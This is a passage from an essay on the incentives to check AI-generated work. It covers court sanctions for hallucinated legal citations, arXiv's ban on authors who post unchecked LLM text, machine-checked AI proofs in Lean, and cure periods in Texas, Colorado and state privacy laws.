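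These refusals follow from the purpose of a fee award, which is to repay the other side for work the fake citations caused. They also give lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations. But unless the judge also imposes a fine, a careless lawyer would pay less when the other side fails to check the citations.

Some judges now criticise opposing lawyers who miss invented citations. The judges in *Dec* said the government lawyers' failure to notice the errors also gave them pause, though to a lesser degree. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* (2026) reports that a Minneapolis court called a similar failure "troubling" and said that courts should not be the last line of defence against fictional cases. The court did not sanction the lawyer, who had cited no fake cases.

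In a dispute over shared custody of a dog, a woman's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Her former partner's lawyer did not notice and cited the same cases in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. A California appeals court agreed that the judge was wrong to rely on them, but held that the man, who also lost a fee award, had given up the right to complain because his lawyer helped cause the error.

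Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope". Requiring lawyers to check their opponents' briefs would also make their clients pay for a second search, when the filing lawyer could have checked once before anyone else relied on the brief. It might also tempt the filing lawyer to leave the work to opponents. Fee awards avoid much of this problem because the careless lawyer pays for the second search, at least when it finds a false citation.

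However, a court can't always count on the second search. In a 2026 Mississippi contract dispute, both sides cited fake cases, and the judge had to find them.

### Whether sanctions deter lawyers

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By Vaquill AI's count, the American decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October 2026. People without lawyers account for more of the American entries than lawyers do, about 885 compared with 587.

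The increase in decisions shows that the early sanctions didn't end the problem, but not whether they reduced it, because the number of decisions also depends on how many lawyers use AI and how often someone notices a fake. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 4% contain invented material, and courts learn of a fifth of those. That produces 80 decisions. If lawyers file 40,000 such briefs the next year, 2% contain invented material, and courts learn of half of those, there will be 400 decisions. The number of decisions would rise fivefold even though the share of bad briefs had halved. The number of bad briefs would still double, from 400 to 800.

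Detection probably improved, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and some courts expect lawyers to check each other's citations. But the errors may also be getting harder to spot. Elrod observed that AI now often produces false quotations from real cases, which are less obvious than cases that do not exist. A fall in the number of decisions would be just as ambiguous, since lawyers might be checking more, AI systems might be making fewer mistakes, or the mistakes might be going unnoticed.

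The database may also lag behind court decisions. On 18 February 2026, Elrod counted 239 American cases in it that involved lawyers. Vaquill AI's later figures imply about 226 such cases from 2025 and earlier, which would leave only 13 for the first seven weeks of 2026. The average for the year up to October was about nine a week. Unless the two counts used different methods, either the pace rose sharply after February or Charlotin added many older decisions later.

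Dollar totals are even less reliable. ComplexDiscovery reports at least $145,000 in sanctions for the first quarter of 2026, but only $250 in February. The Fifth Circuit imposed $2,500 that month, and a Kansas judge fined three lawyers a total of $11,000, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026).

Many judges have concluded that mild penalties don't work. In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens* and made them pay the other side's full legal fees for the appeal, saying that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Both lawyers had been disciplined before for dishonesty or lack of candour, and they refused to answer the court's questions. The judges based their conclusion on the steady stream of new cases. But judges see the lawyers whom earlier fines failed to deter, and can't count those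 who read about a fine and started checking their citations.

Other courts have gone beyond fines. Vaquill AI lists several examples from 2026:

- The Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. One had told the judges three times that AI "was not used" and then said it was possible.
- The judge in the Mississippi contract dispute barred two lawyers from appearing in the district for two years and removed two others from the case for signing or filing work they had not reviewed.
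- Nebraska's Supreme Court dismissed a divorce appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline, after he claimed to have filed the wrong draft.

A judge in New York entered judgment against a company whose lawyer had ignored an opponent's warning about fake cases, filed more AI-generated material and then given mostly untrue answers at a hearing. In June, Oregon's Supreme Court dismissed a petition because of false AI-generated citations, the first time it had dealt with the problem, according to *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (Buckley, 2026).

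The threat of dismissal frightens lawyers, but dismissal makes the client lose the claim, and the client usually had no chance to check the brief. For this reason, Judge Lagesen refused to dismiss the appeal in *Williams*. Suspension punishes the lawyer more directly, although clients may then have to find a new lawyer.

In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado judge fined a lawyer and his firm $3,000 in 2025 over a filing with nearly 30 defective citations. Ten months later, the judge fined them another $5,000 because a new brief misdescribed a trial court's decision as one from an appeals court. *Coomer* and *Fletcher* show that a sanction or a warning can fail to prevent later errors, but they don't show how often. To measure that, a researcher would need to follow everyone who received a first sanction and check their later filings.

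Some lawyers may also be hard to deter because they don't realise they are taking a risk. The associate in *Green Building* thought he was using Copilot only to improve his writing. A larger fine would have influenced him only if he had known that the tool might add cases. Lawyers could learn about such errors from news of other lawyers' sanctions, even if the fines are too small to make checking worth the effort.

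A before-and-after comparison could separate these effects better than a count of decisions. Oregon's rates took effect in December 2025, so researchers could randomly sample briefs filed there before and after that month and look up every citation and quotation, whether or not anyone had complained. They could do the same in a state that did not change its penalties, to account for better AI systems and wider use. If the share of briefs with invented material fell further in Oregon, the rates would be a likely reason, though lawyers elsewhere may also have read about them and become more careful.

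## arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked AI text

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before other experts review it. arXiv, a free online archive, has distributed preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science for more than three decades. Volunteer moderators decide whether a submission is suitable, but they don't review it as a journal would. An author who later finds a mistake can easily upload a new version or withdraw the paper, so researchers have long posted papers first and corrected them later.

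This makes preprints a good test of how easy correction affects checking. A carmaker must pay for a recall, and a lawyer who withdraws a brief may lose a motion, but an author can replace a preprint in a few minutes. An error mostly harms readers, who may already have cited the paper or built on it.

### A penalty for the missing check

On 14 May 2026, Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on the social network X that arXiv will ban authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. After the ban, they can post a paper only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it.

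FlowingData, a statistics blog, reproduces the full announcement. The announcement's examples of such evidence include references to works that don't exist and remarks from the model to the author, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note that the numbers in a table are placeholders.

Authors are responsible for every mistake in their papers, but a mistake alone does not lead to a ban. A careful author can miss a wrong sign in an equation, but trying to look up an invented reference will usually expose it. In the worked example, the penalty for not checking could be smaller than the penalty for the error, but it was hard to tell whether the user had checked. arXiv largely avoids that difficulty by acting only when the text itself shows that the author didn't check.

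The announcement makes no exception for authors who correct or withdraw the paper. A safe harbor like Rule 11's would make arXiv's penalty almost completely ineffective, because authors could post unchecked papers and replace any that drew a complaint.

According to The Next Web, arXiv imposes a ban only after a moderator flags the evidence and a section chair confirms it, and authors can appeal. Timmer (2026) reports that arXiv's leadership has confirmed that this is official policy. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and that readers can report any it misses. He described milder requirements after the ban than Dietterich had, saying that arXiv will ask for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases" and will typically lift the restriction after three such papers.

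arXiv had punished careless authors before, but it had no standard penalty for misusing AI. Dietterich told Nature that it was publicising the penalty as a deterrent.

### How many references are invented

Shortly before the announcement, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), including arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, released a large study of invented references, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Some real references never match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so they used the share of unmatched references before language models became common as a baseline and treated the later increase as invented.

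| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

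A *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer invented references than Zhao and colleagues did. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports the *Lancet* study's figure for late 2025 as 51.3 per 10,000 biomedical papers. The PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% implies about 1,400 per 10,000 papers, 27 times as many. The methods probably explain much of the gap. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that Topaz and colleagues verified only references with an identifying number from a database. An invented reference may not have one. Both studies found a steep rise in invented references. In the *Lancet* study, the share of papers with at least one went from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

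Computer scientists have found the same trend at their own conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained an invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. One reference it describes gave a real title with entirely wrong authors, so searching by title would not reveal the error.

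Authors could have fixed these errors easily, but few did. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Particle News reports that about 98.4% of the papers flagged by the *Lancet* study had not been retracted. Posting first and fixing later therefore works badly for this kind of error, because the author usually doesn't know about it and a reader who does has little reason to report it.

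### Whether one trace condemns a paper

Dietterich defends the ban by arguing that after finding such evidence, "we can't trust anything in the paper". In the *Nature* interview, he asked what else authors are not checking if they miss such simple things.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 papers contain AI text that their authors never checked, and 30 of those 100 include an invented reference. Of the other 900 papers, whose authors were more careful, 9 include one. A paper with an invented reference then has a 77% chance (30 out of 39) of being unchecked, compared with 10% for a paper picked at random. An invented reference is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but in 9 of the 39 cases the authors did check.

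Careful authors can cite invented references by mistake because such references spread. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. An author who searches for one of these titles will find an entry that looks real.

Zhao and colleagues' data partly support Dietterich. Manuscripts that arXiv rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of those it accepted. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so this suggests that invented references tend to come with other faults. But in most affected papers, only a few references were invented. The share of arXiv papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. Parts of a paper with one invented reference among thirty may still be right, but it is reasonable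 to say that a volunteer shouldn't have to find out which parts.

### Enforcement, co-authors and newcomers

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule at scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he says staff would have to judge thousands of cases a year and answer the appeals. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026 (Gault, 2026). If 4% of them contained an invented reference, section chairs would have had about 1,600 cases to confirm that month.

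Richardson adds that selective enforcement would give authors little incentive to check. Suppose checking the references takes an hour, and an unchecked paper has a 10% chance of containing an invented one. If arXiv issued bans for half of the papers with invented references, the threat would make checking worthwhile for anyone willing to work more than 20 hours to avoid a ban. If it issued bans for only 1% of them, checking would be worthwhile only for someone willing to work more than 1,000 hours, about half a working year.

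Free software can now compare a reference list with public databases. If this software cut the check to three minutes, a ban that took up 50 hours of an author's time would be enough even at the 1% rate. Faster checking could therefore make up for weak enforcement, if authors know about the software.

Another difficulty is that arXiv typically holds everyone who agreed to be listed as an author responsible for the whole paper, so one person's carelessness can get a colleague banned for a year. Joint responsibility does give each author a reason to check, because each faces the full ban, whereas a fine might be split among them. Zhao and colleagues found lower rates of invented references in larger teams, perhaps because more people checked, or only because larger teams have more experienced members. arXiv makes an exception for collaborations of thousands of scientists. Sigurðsson said arXiv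 would leave the collaboration to identify and punish whoever posted the paper, though it might suspend that person too.

The rule may also hurt early-career researchers most. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors. A newcomer has less reputation to rely on during a ban and may find it harder to get a paper through peer review afterwards. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, the economist Jim Miller compares relying on a chatbot for references to speeding, which he says deserves a ticket but not the death penalty.

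Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, replies that the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills, companies that sell authorship of papers, and that legitimate authors can appeal. But most affected papers contain only a few invented references, so the rule probably also covers many ordinary researchers. If arXiv made the first ban shorter but imposed it more often, it could deter these researchers just as well and do less damage to those who made one mistake.

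### Removing only the traces

An author can avoid a ban without reading the paper, by running a reference checker and searching for leftover chatbot remarks. In the example of 1,000 papers, this could remove the invented references from all 30 unchecked papers that had them. Readers would then spend less time looking for sources that don't exist, but they would also have no sign that the authors hadn't checked the rest of the text.

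A reference checker also can't detect when a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for. The errors that remain are harder to spot, as with false quotations from real court cases. The rule gives authors a strong reason to check that their references exist, but only a weak reason to check anything else.

arXiv could run a reference checker on every submission itself, but the results would be too unreliable to justify a ban. Tay tested one service on 100 references from two AI search tools made for academic work. It flagged seven as particularly suspicious, and all seven turned out to be real. At that rate, a paper with 30 genuine references would have an 89% chance of at least one false alarm. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented.

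False alarms matter much less if the software only sends the author a list of references to check before the paper appears. This would prevent many errors without anyone having to judge whether the author deserved a ban. Sigurðsson said the hard part is testing such tools and building them into arXiv's systems, especially since they soon become outdated.

### Since the announcement

arXiv does not appear to have published the number of authors it has banned, and nobody seems to have measured whether invented references have become rarer since May. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' search on later papers would help, particularly if arXiv's rate fell while the rates in collections without such a ban kept rising.

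Submissions have not fallen. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at any time. Dietterich explained that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

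The cap addresses moderators' workload, which the ban largely does not. Even a paper with no invented references takes up a moderator's time, and AI lets one person produce many such papers. An author who can submit only two papers a month has some reason to choose the best ones, but the cap doesn't make the author check them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Even if OpenAI had posted the manuscripts on arXiv instead of in its own public repository, arXiv's ban would not have covered the mistake, because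 a wrong sign doesn't prove that nobody checked.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had warned that results without such code might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). Mathematicians could therefore tell which papers needed more caution, whereas arXiv readers usually can't see how carefully an author has checked a paper.

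Machine checking can make it better to check a proof before posting it, even when it would otherwise be better to correct errors later. Suppose a new proof has a 5% chance of a serious error, which would waste 40 hours of the author's time and 300 hours of readers' time. An expert could find 80% of such errors by checking the proof for 60 hours. That would save an average of only 0.05 × 0.8 × 340 = 13.6 hours, so it is better to post the proof and let readers find any error.

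Now suppose an AI system can translate the proof into Lean with an hour of the author's supervision, and that this catches every error. Checking then saves an average of 0.05 × 340 = 17 hours, so posting the proof unchecked becomes wasteful. The author's own share of the saving is 0.05 × 40 = 2 hours, which is more than the hour spent supervising, so even a selfish author would check without the threat of a ban.

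Translating proofs into Lean with AI has quickly become easier. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that translating a research paper this way was difficult in February and produced very poor code, but that by November it was much easier and more than a dozen mathematicians in Taylor's field had verified their papers with it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to produce and verify the Lean version of one of its best-known results, a proof about the equations of fluid flow, in 17 hours.

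Someone still has to confirm that the computer checked the right theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the Lean versions were finished. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily trust it too much.

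Reading the statement of a theorem usually takes much less work than reading its proof. Taylor, who had little programming experience, needed about ten hours of classes before he could confirm that Lean versions of his papers were correct. Some statements are much harder to check. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, has about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

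Easy verification can also change how mathematicians work before they publish. A paper in Taylor's field may run to more than 100 pages, with five or six parts that all have to fit together. Taylor and his colleagues use Lean to verify parts as they go, which lets them take bigger risks with the rest, much as undo let people explore in the map experiment.

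## Cure periods in AI and privacy laws

arXiv can ban an author for a first offence. Several American privacy laws, and two recent state laws on AI, give firms a second chance. Before the state's attorney general can sue, the office has to tell the firm what it did wrong and wait 30 or 60 days. A firm that fixes the problem within this cure period pays no penalty. The arrangement resembles the 21 days that lawyers get to withdraw a federal court filing, except that the warning comes from a regulator instead of an opponent.

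### Why a firm might wait for the notice

Suppose a law requires a lender to test its AI system for errors before using it on loan applications. Testing and repairing the system costs $40,000. If the lender skips this, the regulator has a 10% chance of noticing, in which case the lender has to do the same work in a hurry for $60,000. Waiting therefore costs the lender $6,000 on average, $34,000 less than testing and repairing the system beforehand.

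Without a cure period, a $340,000 fine would be enough to make the lender test first, because a 10% chance of paying $400,000 in total costs $40,000 on average. With a cure period, even a $10 million fine would make no difference to a lender that is sure it can fix the system in time, because it would never have to pay. Testing first would become the cheaper choice only if the regulator noticed more than two thirds of violations.

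Whether waiting is worse overall than testing depends on how much the untested system's mistakes cost applicants. If they cost applicants $80,000 on average, waiting is moral hazard, because it costs $86,000 in total to avoid a $40,000 test. If they cost applicants only $5,000, waiting costs $11,000 in total and is an efficient substitute for testing, even though it breaks the law. The lender has no financial reason to care which case it is in unless it must also compensate applicants, and neither Texas nor Colorado expressly makes compensation part of a cure.

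Real firms are less certain than this lender. They may doubt that they can fix a fault in 60 days or that the regulator will accept the repair, and they may worry about bad publicity. Because of these doubts, the threat of a fine still has some influence on a firm that hasn't yet received a notice.

### The Texas law

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* regulates the development and use of AI systems and has been in force since 1 January 2026. If the attorney general decides that someone has violated it, the office must send a written notice and wait 60 days before suing. To avoid the lawsuit, a firm must not only fix the violation and document how it did so, but also change its internal policies to prevent further violations.

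A firm that does not cure a violation faces one of these penalties:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable, or for breaking the written statement that the firm gave about its cure
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court considers incurable
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

The daily penalty gives firms a strong reason to respond to a notice, since 30 days of delay can cost up to $1.2 million, but hardly any reason to act before one arrives. The penalty for incurable violations gives them a reason to act earlier, because no repair can avoid it. If the lender in the example thought there was a 20% chance that a court would call its violation incurable, a $200,000 penalty would raise the average cost of waiting from $6,000 to $10,000. With ten such violations, the average cost would rise to $46,000, and the lender would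 test first. The act doesn't define which violations are curable, so a cautious firm has some reason to assume that its own are not.

However, the act rarely penalises carelessness. It prohibits developing or using an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and evidence that the system treats one group worse is not enough by itself to prove intent. Several other prohibitions also depend on intent. An analysis of the bill for the Texas Legislature mentions testimony that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias or make harmful mistakes, but failing to test for such bias doesn't by itself violate the ban on discrimination, with or without a cure period. The cure period matters more for duties that don't depend on intent, such as a health-care provider's duty to tell patients that it uses AI.

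Texas has a separate defence against liability for firms that discover a violation through their own testing, including "red-team" testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. An internal review also counts if the firm substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The attorney general can't seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, so finding a violation before release doesn't put a firm at risk of them.

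The defence rewards looking for violations, but it also covers a firm that learns of one from a customer or anyone else who complains, so a firm can test nothing, wait for complaints and get the same protection. The wording of the defence also doesn't require the firm to report the violation or fix it, though a court might be unsympathetic to a firm that did neither.

The cure period also makes the defence less valuable. If a violation is curable, the firm can already avoid the penalty by fixing it after a notice, so it gains little by paying for tests. If the violation is incurable and the attorney general has a 10% chance of finding it, the defence saves the firm up to $20,000 on average. The cure period and the defence would work better together if only firms that had tested their systems could use the cure period.

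A firm may be unlikely to receive a notice. The attorney general can demand information about an AI system after someone complains through the office's website. It is unclear whether the office can do so on its own initiative, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*. A job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI system may not know there is anything to complain about.

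### The Colorado law

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, put much more weight on checking beforehand. Firms that built or used high-risk AI systems would have had to take reasonable care, run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact every year. Critics said this would stifle innovation, and the legislature dropped these duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, after two years of delays, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review (2026) describes it as narrower and more practical.

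The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when automated technology materially influences a decision about matters such as a job, a home, a loan or insurance. The firm must tell people that it uses the technology and explain a bad outcome within 30 days. The affected person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and can't simply defer to the system. Colorado has therefore largely replaced verification with correction, because a human may not properly check the system's output until someone harmed by it asks.

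The cure period adds a second layer of correction, this time for firms that fail in these duties. If the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, the office must send the firm a notice and allow it 60 days to fix the violation. Some failures are hard to cure. A firm can send a rejected job applicant a late explanation, but it may already have hired someone else.

The attorney general can skip the cure period if the office can show that a firm violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The lender in the example knew that it was breaking the law and planned to wait for a notice, so in Colorado it would risk losing the chance to cure. But the exception for knowing violations also leaves a firm that audits its system, finds a violation and is slow to fix it in a worse position than one that never looked. Texas's defence for self-discovered violations gives firms a reason to look, and Colorado's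 law has no equivalent.

The exception for repeated violations limits how often a firm can rely on being warned, but the effect depends on how courts count violations. If a firm failed to notify 5,000 applicants, a court might count one violation or 5,000. If it counted 5,000, the firm could be a repeat violator before it received its first notice.

| | Texas | Colorado | Effect on checking before deployment |
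|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cure | 60 days | 60 days, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible | Weakens it, because a firm can wait for the notice |
| Knowing or repeat violators | Also get 60 days | May get no cure period | Colorado discourages deliberate waiting, but also discourages firms from finding out |
| Violations that can't be cured | $80,000 to $200,000 each | Up to $20,000 each, with no cure period | Strengthens it, especially in Texas |
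| Violations the firm finds itself | Defence against liability | No special defence | Texas rewards looking, but also waiting for complaints |
| End of the right to cure | None | 1 January 2030 | Colorado's firms can rely on it for only three years |

Colorado's attorney general must report every January, starting in 2028, how many cure periods the office offered and how many firms failed to fix their violations in time. This duty expires in 2030 along with the right to cure, because both are in the same subsection. The law therefore guarantees only two reports, in 2028 and 2029, and neither can show what changed after firms lost the right.

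The legislature also expected enforcement to be modest. For the fiscal year in which the law takes effect, it gave the state's law department $46,190, assuming enforcement would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Existing staff can help, but a firm that reads the budget could reasonably conclude that it probably won't receive a notice.

People can still sue firms under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and a fix within the 60-day cure period doesn't end such a lawsuit. The new law also voids any contract in which a developer or a user of AI shifts the damages for its own discriminatory conduct to the other, with an exception for developers whose system someone used in an unintended way. Both therefore still have a reason to check for bias, although they can buy insurance.

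### What privacy regulators found

Neither AI law has produced enforcement figures comparable to those from state privacy laws, which have used cure periods for longer. California's privacy law gave firms 30 days to cure a violation after receiving notice. In July 2021, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75% of firms that received a notice had changed their practices in time, as Duball reports in *California attorney general offers CCPA enforcement update, launches reporting tool*. The other 25% were still within their 30 days or under investigation, so the final share may have been higher. Bonta did not say how many notices his office had sent. His office also published 27 examples, and in every one the firm had cured the violation and paid no penalty, according to Hutnik and Schneider (2021), in *CCPA Update*.

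Connecticut gave firms 60 days to cure violations. After six months, the Connecticut Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024) counted more than a dozen notices. Many firms had responded quickly, and some had gone beyond what the office asked. Others had made changes that did not fully resolve the problem, and every case needed further work. The office could not yet tell how many firms had fully cured their violations. A figure like California's depends on whether the regulator counts every firm that responded or only those that fully cured their violations.

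The Connecticut Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025) covers the following year. By then, the office had sent more than two dozen notices about firms' privacy notices, and nearly all of the firms had taken steps to comply. Yet the office kept finding other firms with glaring faults, including privacy notices they had not updated for years. An unknown number of firms that the office had not contacted had apparently done nothing.

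Some firms don't act even after a cure notice. TicketNetwork, which runs an online ticket marketplace, received one in November 2023 because its privacy notice was hard to read, left out important rights, and offered ways to use those rights that didn't work. It had 60 days to fix these problems but took until December 2024. It then paid $85,000 in Connecticut's first settlement under the law, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026). If TicketNetwork had fixed the problems within the 60 days, it would have paid nothing for the months when its customers couldn't use their rights.

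Oregon's experience was similar. In the first year of its privacy law, the state received 214 complaints, 91 of them about firms and data that the law seemed to cover. It opened and closed 38 cases by sending a letter that gave the firm 30 days to fix the problem. One unusual rule in the law lets people ask for a list of the specific companies that have received their data. More than a year after the law took effect, many of the firms people had complained about still failed to follow this rule in some way, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025). These firms aren't typical, since people complain about the worst ones, but the figures show that some firms did not comply until someone pointed out the fault.

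The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) asked New Jersey for its cure letters and received ten, which alleged 37 violations. All ten recipients had resolved their cases, but the state released only letters from resolved cases, so they cannot be used to estimate a cure rate.

The letters are more useful for showing what regulators notice. Almost all of the 37 alleged violations concerned privacy notices and website links, which anyone can inspect. Only one concerned inadequate data security. Outsiders seldom see an AI system's mistakes, just as they seldom see poor data security. A regulator that relied on cure letters for AI would therefore probably find a smaller share of violations, and firms would have even more reason to wait.

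Troutman Pepper Locke also compared some of the firms' privacy notices before and after the letters. The changes mostly concerned the faults the state had listed. One firm made only modest revisions, and another replaced its notice nearly a year later, perhaps for other reasons. A firm may fix only the faults the regulator lists, just as some lawyers remove only the fake citations a judge has found.

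### What a high cure rate can't show

Bonta's 75% figure is evidence that notices get firms to comply, but it doesn't measure how many firms obeyed the law without one, because it covers only firms that had apparently broken the law.

States with very different levels of compliance can report the same cure rate. Suppose two states have 10,000 firms each, and 9,500 comply on their own in the first but only 1,000 do in the second. Each regulator finds 40 violators and sends them notices, and 30 of them cure their violations in time. Both states can report a 75% cure rate, although 470 firms are still breaking the law in the first state and 8,970 in the second.

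A high cure rate could mean that firms are waiting for a notice before they comply. If compliance takes one afternoon, nearly every firm that gets a notice will manage it in 30 days, and a firm that knows this has little reason to comply earlier. The lawyer Charlotte Lunday told Duball it was unsurprising that many firms had relied on California's cure period, particularly where the law was ambiguous. Her comment is one lawyer's impression, but it is closer to evidence about whether firms wait than the 75% figure is.

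A random sample of firms would be much more informative. Researchers could look at archived copies of websites, as Murciano-Goroff and colleagues did with Apache, and count how many had a lawful privacy notice before and after a state's right to cure ended. Connecticut's right expired at the end of 2024 and Oregon's a year later, so each state could serve as a comparison for the other. Many firms use one privacy notice for the whole country, which would make a difference between the states harder to detect. For AI systems, researchers would also need access to the systems or their decisions.

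### Reasons for offering a cure period and ending it

Bonta said that most firms want to comply and will do so once they know how, and that the state wanted compliance instead of "gotchas". This amounts to an argument for warning firms first, though he did not say whether he supported the right to cure. Firms in a new field may struggle to work out what a law requires, and regulators can use a notice to explain it. New Jersey, for example, faulted firms in eight of its ten letters for not providing a conspicuous way to appeal that was similar enough to their process for making requests. A careful firm could have misjudged how similar the two had to be, and fining it might have done little except make other firms spend money on unnecessary precautions.

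TicketNetwork, by contrast, didn't need a regulator's interpretation of the law to discover that its own web forms didn't work. A cure period makes more sense for mistakes about what the law means than for faults a firm could have found by checking.

Duball notes that disagreement over the right to cure had held up privacy bills in some states, while Colorado passed a privacy law in which the right expires. An expiry date looks like a political compromise between business groups that want a warning and people who want firms to comply from the start. It also fits the argument about unclear laws, since regulators' letters and guidance should make a law clearer within a few years, after which a cure period mainly helps firms that haven't tried to comply.

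Regulators can keep sending warnings after firms lose the right to cure violations. The Oregon Department of Justice said in its *Quarterly Enforcement Report* (2025) that cure letters had been its main method of enforcement, and that from January 2026 it would no longer have to offer firms a chance to fix violations first. The state can still write to a small firm that made an honest mistake, but a firm that planned to wait for a letter can't count on getting one. This uncertainty restores some of the incentive to check beforehand, but it also gives officials more discretion over whom to forgive.

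### Penalties afterwards or checks beforehand

Cure periods belong to an older debate about whether the law should require precautions in advance or make people pay for harm afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that making firms pay afterwards works better when they know more than the regulator about their risks, and that it saves administrative work because the law gets involved only when something goes wrong. Rules in advance work better when the harm could exceed what a firm can pay, or when the firm is likely to escape a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that combining the two is often best.

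AI firms usually know much more than regulators about their systems, which favours holding firms liable for harm afterwards over setting rules in advance. But many victims never learn that an AI system made a mistake about them, which weakens liability and favours rules in advance. A cure period weakens liability further by letting a firm escape a penalty even when the regulator has found the violation.

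A cure period can also undermine rules that require action in advance. If a law requires a test before deployment, but the regulator can punish a missing test only after giving notice and waiting 60 days, a firm can put off the test.

Brian Galle's *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (2015) defends regulating in advance, partly because people give too little weight to penalties that may come much later. A manager who wants to launch this quarter may care about the cost of a test today but hardly think about a possible lawsuit in three years. A cure period makes that distant penalty even smaller. The main objection to regulating in advance is that the regulator may require the wrong precautions. This is a serious worry for AI because a test that legislators write into law may be out of date before the law takes effect.

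Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, published in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2026, ask when a firm will investigate a product's possible harm if the regulator can act only after launch. The firm has limited resources. If it spends a share p of them on investigating harm, it discovers the harm with probability p and makes the result public, but it has less left for developing the product. Its expected profit is

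F(1 − p) × [pK + (1 − p)U],

where F(1 − p) is the chance that development succeeds, K is the profit it expects if the harm is known at launch, and U is the profit it expects if the harm is unknown. The firm investigates only if K is sufficiently larger than U.

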